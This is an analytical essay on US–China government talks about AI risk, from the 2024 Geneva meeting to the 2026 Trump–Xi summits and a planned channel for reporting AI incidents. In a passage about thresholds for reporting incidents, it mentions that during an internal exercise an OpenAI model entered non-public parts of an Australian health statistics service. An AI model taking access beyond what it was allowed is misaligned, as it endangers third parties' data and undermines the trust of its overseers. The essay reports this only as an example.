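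Leaders can also support a meeting without attending it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argues in ChinaTalk that public backing from the two presidents gives their officials political cover for practical work. The Geneva delegates had such backing because Biden and Xi had agreed in person to hold the talks.

The delegates' modest rank is therefore weak evidence of low commitment, but it is still some evidence. In January 2026, Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* called for "sustained, senior-level diplomacy" (Sullivan 2026). By that May, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was leading American discussions about new talks, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. If governments send more senior people as a subject becomes more urgent to them, AI was less urgent in 2024.

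### The claim of a mismatch

The most common complaint about the delegations concerns expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Geneva meeting "a mismatch". They write that Chhabra and Center led a team of technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Singer had made the same contrast two months earlier. So had Rush Doshi, who, according to The Decoder, led the negotiations for the Biden administration. Doshi said Beijing had limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. The White House named Chhabra and Center as its leaders in Geneva, so Doshi may have worked on the earlier diplomacy.

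Both governments' lists of participants contradict the simplest version of this claim. They include China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was already enforcing rules on generative AI, so it arguably had more experience of regulating the technology than any American agency at the talks.

"Technical experts" also overstates the expertise of the two American leaders. An August 2024 Project Syndicate commentary describes both as officials who focus mainly on emerging technology policy, which is different from building or testing AI models. Some of their colleagues may have known much more about the technology.

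However, the lists name agencies and hardly any people, so they don't show how well prepared the delegates were. China's science ministry might have sent a specialist in machine learning, or someone from its international office whose only preparation was a briefing paper. Singer and Doshi may know which it sent.

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. After the talks, Geopolitechs pointed out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had given the lead to its department for relations with the United States, although its arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. The newsletter inferred that Beijing treated the talks mainly as part of US–China relations, much as it had treated talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. Two years later, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described the Chinese technical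 ministries as supporting agencies.

Diplomats are a normal choice for official talks. In a report on an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand that month, DefenseScoop (2024) described government dialogues in general as the business of "professional diplomats and other government insiders".

### What people who were there have said

Participants' accounts support the claim that the conversation drifted. Four people who attended spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said that the Americans arrived with high hopes but were disappointed when the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not give the four attendees' nationalities, but their account focuses on American hopes, and no comparable Chinese account seems to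 exist. Neither Chhabra nor Center appears to have described the meeting publicly in any detail.

Sullivan, who was not a delegate, gave a somewhat kinder account. He wrote that "diplomats and experts" from both countries had met, which hardly suggests a mismatch. He conceded that the session produced no significant results but said the two sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work, though he did not list them. He and Wang had arranged the talks, so he had a reason to describe them generously.

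Even if the drift happened as the four attendees say, the make-up of the Chinese delegation may not have caused it. Xi himself had complained about the restrictions at Woodside, so any Chinese delegation would probably have raised them. The Americans brought officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, though they may have done so because the department also housed the new US AI Safety Institute.

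Chinese scientists may not have shared the Americans' priorities either. Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several expert discussions on AI governance in the months before the talks, reports that the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took the catastrophic risks of advanced models seriously. Most of the Chinese experts worried more about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go, and some thought their country was already ahead in regulation. Geopolitechs also reports that the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence that Washington was willing or able to regulate AI. A delegation of such experts might have discussed testing more fluently but still ended up talking about chips.

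Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times a similar explanation. He said Chinese officials regarded American talk of losing control of AI as "a bit abstract", because China was concentrating on applying the technology across its economy. The Americans were worrying about much more general systems, which their companies were racing to build. On this view, the Chinese delegates said what their government believed.

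Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious. He told the newspaper that he doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in such systems and unaware of their dangers. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. If he is right, China may have called the risks academic as a bargaining tactic, since a government that admits it fears an accident has less leverage when it asks for chips in return for cooperation. But Remler's evidence was recent remarks by Chinese AI developers, which may reveal little about what Yang's team believed in 2024.

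The choice of Yang is therefore fairly good evidence of what Beijing thought the meeting was about, but little evidence of its intentions. Beijing would have put him in charge whether it wanted steadier relations with Washington or wanted the chips in order to overtake the United States.

### Whether the meeting was "shambolic"

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast published in July 2026. He said the lack of preparation led the two sides to arrive with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. He wanted diplomats to align those expectations before the next talks.

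Hass helped run Xi's previous state visit to the United States and had spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. But he was outside government in 2024 and gave no examples of what had gone wrong.

His verdict seems hard to reconcile with public accounts of the preparations. American officials said before the meeting that the two governments had discussed its agenda and goals several times, and China-US Focus described months of preparation. The Japan Times mentioned that the meeting departed from its script when a coffee machine broke.

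Both accounts can be true, because two governments can discuss an agenda repeatedly without agreeing on it. Their announcements the day before the meeting suggest that this happened, since the White House named one subject and the Chinese Foreign Ministry named three. Both delegations could have prepared thoroughly, but for different agendas.

The participants' account also gives Hass some support. American officials had told reporters to expect no concrete results, yet the four attendees describe high hopes. If the Americans really were surprised by how quickly the conversation turned to export controls, they had not prepared well for the topic their counterparts were most likely to raise.

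One possible reason is that AI specialists and China specialists expect different things from such talks. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve possible subjects for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The safety group was more hopeful about nearly every subject. Kimmel drew most of the thirteen from his own contacts and ran the survey in 2026, so the results are only suggestive. Still, a team of technology specialists might well have gone to Geneva expecting more than people with experience of negotiating with China would have.

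### Low commitment or poor execution

The evidence suggests that the US administration cared about the meeting. It discussed the agenda for months, consulted its allies and drew delegates from three parts of the government. If the Americans were still badly prepared, poor execution seems a likelier explanation than indifference.

Inexperience is a likely cause. As late as September 2026, Kimmel wrote that both governments were still in the early stages of working out their positions on AI risk and recruiting experts. In May 2024 they had even less to draw on, and no earlier meeting to use as a model.

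Another possible explanation is that the two governments left the agenda loose on purpose. A single agenda would have required Washington to accept bargaining over export controls or Beijing to drop the subject, and neither was willing. A loose agenda allowed them to meet in the spring, as they had said they would. More of the groundwork that Hass recommends might have produced a better meeting, or it might have led to several more months of argument and no meeting before the American election in November.

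Low urgency plausibly explains why China's delegation came to present its government's position and protest about chips. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang genuinely believed some cooperation was necessary and had authorized the talks, but saw them as the start of a long process and felt much less urgency than the Americans. This would not make China untrustworthy, since a government in no hurry to discuss a danger may still have no wish to exploit its rival.

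Thorough preparation would not have proved good faith either. A government that went to Geneva to learn about American models, or to get the chip controls loosened, also had good reason to choose its delegates carefully and brief them well. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret a report by Quartz (2026) that China wanted the next AI talks to be technical rather than political and expected to spend a month deciding which officials to send.

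## Whether the meeting opened a lasting channel

Poor preparation matters less if the purpose of the Geneva talks was to start a conversation. Some observers value the meeting mainly as a channel, a standing way for the two governments to talk about AI. On this view, the meeting's value depends on whether the governments used the channel again and what they did with it, so it doesn't matter that attending required little of them and revealed little about their intentions.

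### Talking without trust

A week after the meeting, Harjani wrote for RSIS that the talks mattered most as a precedent for discussions that could improve understanding and reduce the risk of miscommunication. A precedent is useful because officials who propose a second meeting do not have to defend the idea of meeting. Harjani also suggested that future talks address human control over nuclear weapons. He thought this was urgent because China's arsenal had grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024, although the United States still had 3,708.

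Patell and Guest see diplomacy as a way for governments to negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices, and then to monitor them. Talks also let officials point out where interests overlap. For example, if American AI helped to eradicate diseases, China would benefit too and might fear American progress less. Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions can change, so continuing contact, which gives a rival fresh evidence, is worth more than one assurance. By that standard, a single meeting without follow-up is worth very little.

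R. David Edelman, a former American official who now directs a project on technology and national security at MIT, took part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, he said that this dialogue depended on mutual interest because the two governments did not trust each other. He later made the same case for official talks, arguing that both countries fear terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or to hack. He compared such talks to those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

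If Edelman is right, the governments don't need to reassure each other before they talk, but talks of this kind can't reassure them much either. Neither government gains from a terrorist's biological weapon, so an untrustworthy government would help prevent it as readily as a trustworthy one. The more obvious the shared interest, the less a government reveals about itself by acting on it. A channel could therefore be very useful without making either government less suspicious of the other.

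### Why Biden held no second round

The Biden administration never held another round of the talks. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that it "tried once" to have an AI dialogue with China, and Xiao found that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI in the two years after Geneva.

It is unclear why no second round followed. Washington does not seem to have abandoned the talks deliberately, since Fick said in June 2024 that it wanted to continue them, and Sullivan later wrote that the two sides had identified areas of risk for further work. The American delegates' reported disappointment may have made a second round less of a priority or made them want to try again.

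China had more reason to let the talks lapse. Its delegates had got nothing on export controls, and Sullivan thought its leaders felt much less urgency about AI than the Americans did. China also put off nuclear arms control talks that July because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But it announced that decision and is not known to have announced a similar one about AI, so the arms sales are at best a partial explanation for the lapse in the AI talks.

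Timing may have mattered just as much. The two governments had taken six months to get from Woodside to Geneva. At that pace, the second round would have come in mid-November 2024, just after the American presidential election, when Biden's officials had about two months left in office. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, so Beijing could reasonably have doubted that any agreement with Biden's team would last.

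These explanations are conjecture, and several may be true at once. Whichever is right, the precedent set in Geneva was too weak to keep the talks going despite fairly ordinary obstacles, such as an election and a disappointing first meeting.

### The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as MacCarthy and Schonander recall. Washington had wanted this pledge from China before Geneva, and Harjani had proposed the subject for the next talks. The declaration is therefore the best candidate for a result of the Geneva meeting.

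Little evidence connects the talks to the statement, which came six months later. But if The Japan Times was right that both delegations in Geneva spoke of preventing a computer-triggered nuclear war, the talks may have helped prepare the pledge.

But the United States had made its own commitment in 2022 and was already urging China to match it before the delegations met in Geneva. The statement came from a meeting between the two presidents, whose staffs could have negotiated it without the Geneva delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander discuss both the statement and the Geneva meeting in their commentary but do not connect them.

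The statement was a somewhat better signal than anything China had said in Geneva. If Tong Zhao was right that Chinese leaders found the subject politically unappealing, they overcame some reluctance to make the statement. But it was not a formal agreement and did not provide for inspections, so neither government could use it to check how the other controlled its weapons.

### The gap in 2025

The official AI channel went unused throughout 2025, Trump's first year back in office. Trump and Xi met at Gimhae Air Base in South Korea that year, but no AI dialogue followed until 2026. The suspension Harjani feared had more or less happened, although neither government seems to have formally ended the talks.

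By September 2025 Chhabra, one of the two officials who had led the US team in Geneva, had left government and was working at Anthropic. The new administration also had other AI priorities. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, its July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American open-source models because of their "geostrategic value".

Other contacts survived the change of government. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been running for seven years by mid-2026. Edelman argues that such dialogues have an advantage over official ones because experts can explore ideas in detail while governments can still deny any connection with them. Officials are also too busy to work out every proposal themselves. But unofficial dialogues cannot commit a government to anything.

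China was also not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched in November 2024 to share research and testing methods. But it kept talking to the United States about trade. By September 2026, the two governments had reached their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, where their officials discussed AI again.

### The revival of official talks in 2026

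Trump and Xi made most of the decisions about renewed AI talks at their 2026 summits in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit | Agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue |
| 20 September | Trade consultations in New York | A first exchange on AI within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agreement on an AI dialogue, a next round in November and a channel for reporting incidents |
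| 19 November | Shenzhen meeting | An understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, by the American account |

After the Beijing summit, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, confirmed that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue.

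The talks in New York came four months later. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one. Xinhua mentioned AI only in the last sentence of its report on the day's trade negotiations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman later called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That was accurate, since the Geneva talks had not been part of any trade negotiation.

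A few days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of the technology, according to the Chinese readout cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026). The White House had used the word "misuse" in a complaint about China in 2024, but Xi used it for a problem that both countries could work on together. This probably made misuse easier to discuss, but it left open whose conduct needed to change.

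Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, as an outcome of the state visit, the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government continued to call it the AI dialogue.

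The September agreement left most of the details for later. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report, and a larger role for other countries in the discussion.

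The incident channel could become one of the more burdensome commitments that Patell and Guest have in mind. A government that reports a loss of control over one of its models admits an embarrassing weakness. Honest reporting would hurt a government more if it secretly planned to use such models against the other side, so the practice might help distinguish trustworthy governments from untrustworthy ones. But this works only if each government can tell when the other has failed to report an incident it should have reported.

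In mid-November, the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Setting a threshold could be hard. EconoTimes reported that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. It is not obvious whether a government should warn a rival about such an incident.

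### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump is therefore unlikely to offer China limits on American AI, though he may still want to exchange information about testing.

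Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by super intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which the two sides agreed that neither should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover an AI system choosing a single target, while the second might allow that if a person had approved the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

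The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention military AI. The only new agreement it described was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

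After Geneva, the Chinese Foreign Ministry described more common ground than the White House did, but this time the Americans reported the broader agreement. Bessent may still be right, since Xi's principle would cover weapons too, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

The understanding was a weak signal of restraint, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a machine made a particular military decision, and nobody has publicly defined a "major" operation. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

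### The round planned for November

It is unclear whether the November round took place or, if it did, who led it. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a picture caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The caption appeared with a commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in which Abiri (2026) argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system.

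By then, the governments had convened another new body, the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had also agreed to set up in 2026. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that meeting six days later, so a short silence about the AI round would not prove that the governments had failed to hold it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

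A missed deadline would be a bad sign for the channel, but only a minor one if the round took place soon afterwards. If the governments did meet in November, they had already done something they failed to do after Geneva.

### How 2026 differed from 2024

The renewed talks involved more senior people and produced more announcements, but the United States again tightened its restrictions on China around the same time.

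| | Geneva, May 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | A White House senior director, an acting special envoy and a Chinese director-general | The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier in New York |
| Format | A separate meeting on AI | Part of trade consultations, with a separate dialogue to follow |
| Announced results | None | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, plus an understanding on military AI by Bessent's account |
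| Next round | None announced | Set for November |
| American pressure | Revoked Huawei licences, 37 Entity List additions and new tariffs within eight days | New limits on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting |

The difference in seniority is partly misleading. Bessent and He Lifeng outranked everyone in Geneva, but they had come to New York to negotiate on trade, with AI as only one subject. The Geneva delegates had seven hours for AI alone and may well have discussed it in more depth. Presidential involvement became more frequent, with AI coming up at three presidential meetings in about six months, but it was not new, since Biden and Xi had personally agreed at Woodside to hold the first talks.

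The two governments announced more in 2026, but most of it concerned talks between them. Neither promised to limit what its AI companies could build. They also described the agenda differently, as they had before Geneva. Bessent expected to discuss testing before release and human authority over important decisions, while China's public summary of the dialogue listed only risks and benefits. The incident channel is the most important addition because officials could use it between meetings.

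On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. As in May 2024, China went ahead with the meeting anyway. Ng noted that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

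One possible reason is that China needed American chips less than before. Bessent said Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but had ordered few, because China was trying to develop its own. He had an interest in playing down the effects of American policy, but his account fits MLex's earlier report that relief from the controls had become less urgent for Beijing. China had also tended to respond less sharply to technology restrictions than to disputes over Taiwan.

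Chip controls remained a difficult subject. George Chen of the Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and semiconductors, and that the two governments might start with easier subjects to build trust. If they did, AI talks could continue for some time without addressing the dispute over chip controls that China had raised in Geneva.

### Whether Geneva led to the revival

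The 2026 talks did not necessarily result from the Geneva meeting. If Geneva had opened a lasting channel, officials would probably have resumed it without a new agreement between presidents, the same offices would have led the talks, and officials would have referred to what their predecessors had discussed. In 2026, Trump and Xi had to agree again to hold a dialogue, and trade officials led the first exchange. Xinhua wrote in September that the two countries had agreed to "establish" a dialogue. The "next round" mentioned in the same report presumably followed the exchange in New York, not the one in Geneva.

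There are some signs of continuity. On 28 September, Guo said that China was willing to continue its exchanges with the United States through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China used the same name for the Geneva talks, so the Foreign Ministry may regard the two as parts of one series. Guo also repeated China's position from 2024 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. But he did not mention Geneva, and he described the dialogue as part of the new "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Xi credits to himself and Trump.

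Bessent also presented the dialogue as new. The silence about Geneva is only weak evidence that the 2024 talks made no difference, because Trump's officials have little reason to credit the Biden administration, and Beijing has good reason to let Trump take credit.

People outside government are more willing to discuss the first meeting, mostly as a warning. Hass wanted to use its diplomatic failures as a lesson for the new talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander feared that the two sides would again send mismatched delegations. A disappointing meeting can still be useful if the next team learns from it. Hass's main advice was to align the agendas in advance, but in November the two governments were still describing the agenda differently.

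Edelman comes closest to seeing Trump's approach as a continuation of Biden's. He told the Brookings podcast that there was "real nonpartisan continuity across administrations" in the belief that the two countries had to talk about AI. But he was describing a concern that both administrations shared, which could have led to new talks even if the Geneva meeting had never happened.

New dangers explain the revival better. MacCarthy and Schonander identify the turning point as 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company decided not to release the model publicly and created a programme called Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems. By July it had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a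 Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Both sides had reason to worry, China because it could not examine the new capability and Americans because they did not know who would develop or steal the next one.

The timing fits this explanation. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about five weeks after the Mythos announcement, and Bessent immediately spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. In July Hass said that AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks and the threat to critical infrastructure were driving the talks. Edelman was struck to hear Chinese counterparts say that the technology was moving too fast for their own government to keep up. Participants in the Geneva talks, by contrast, said that Chinese delegates there had dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern.

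Better relations between the two presidents are another likely cause. They planned to meet four times in 2026, had extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, and were discussing AI alongside farm exports, Taiwan and the war with Iran, so a dialogue on AI was fairly easy to add. No AI dialogue followed their 2025 meeting at Gimhae, which suggests that contact between the presidents was not enough by itself. But relations had also improved by May 2026, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to Mythos. Most likely the new dangers made AI urgent and the summits made it easy to agree to talk, and neither explanation depends on the Geneva meeting.

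The best support for the view that the meeting opened a lasting channel comes from Hass's experience. He said that progress over the seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. The two-year gap after Geneva might fit the same pattern. But the Brookings–Tsinghua participants kept meeting through the unproductive periods, whereas the official talks lapsed after one meeting and it took two presidents to restart them.
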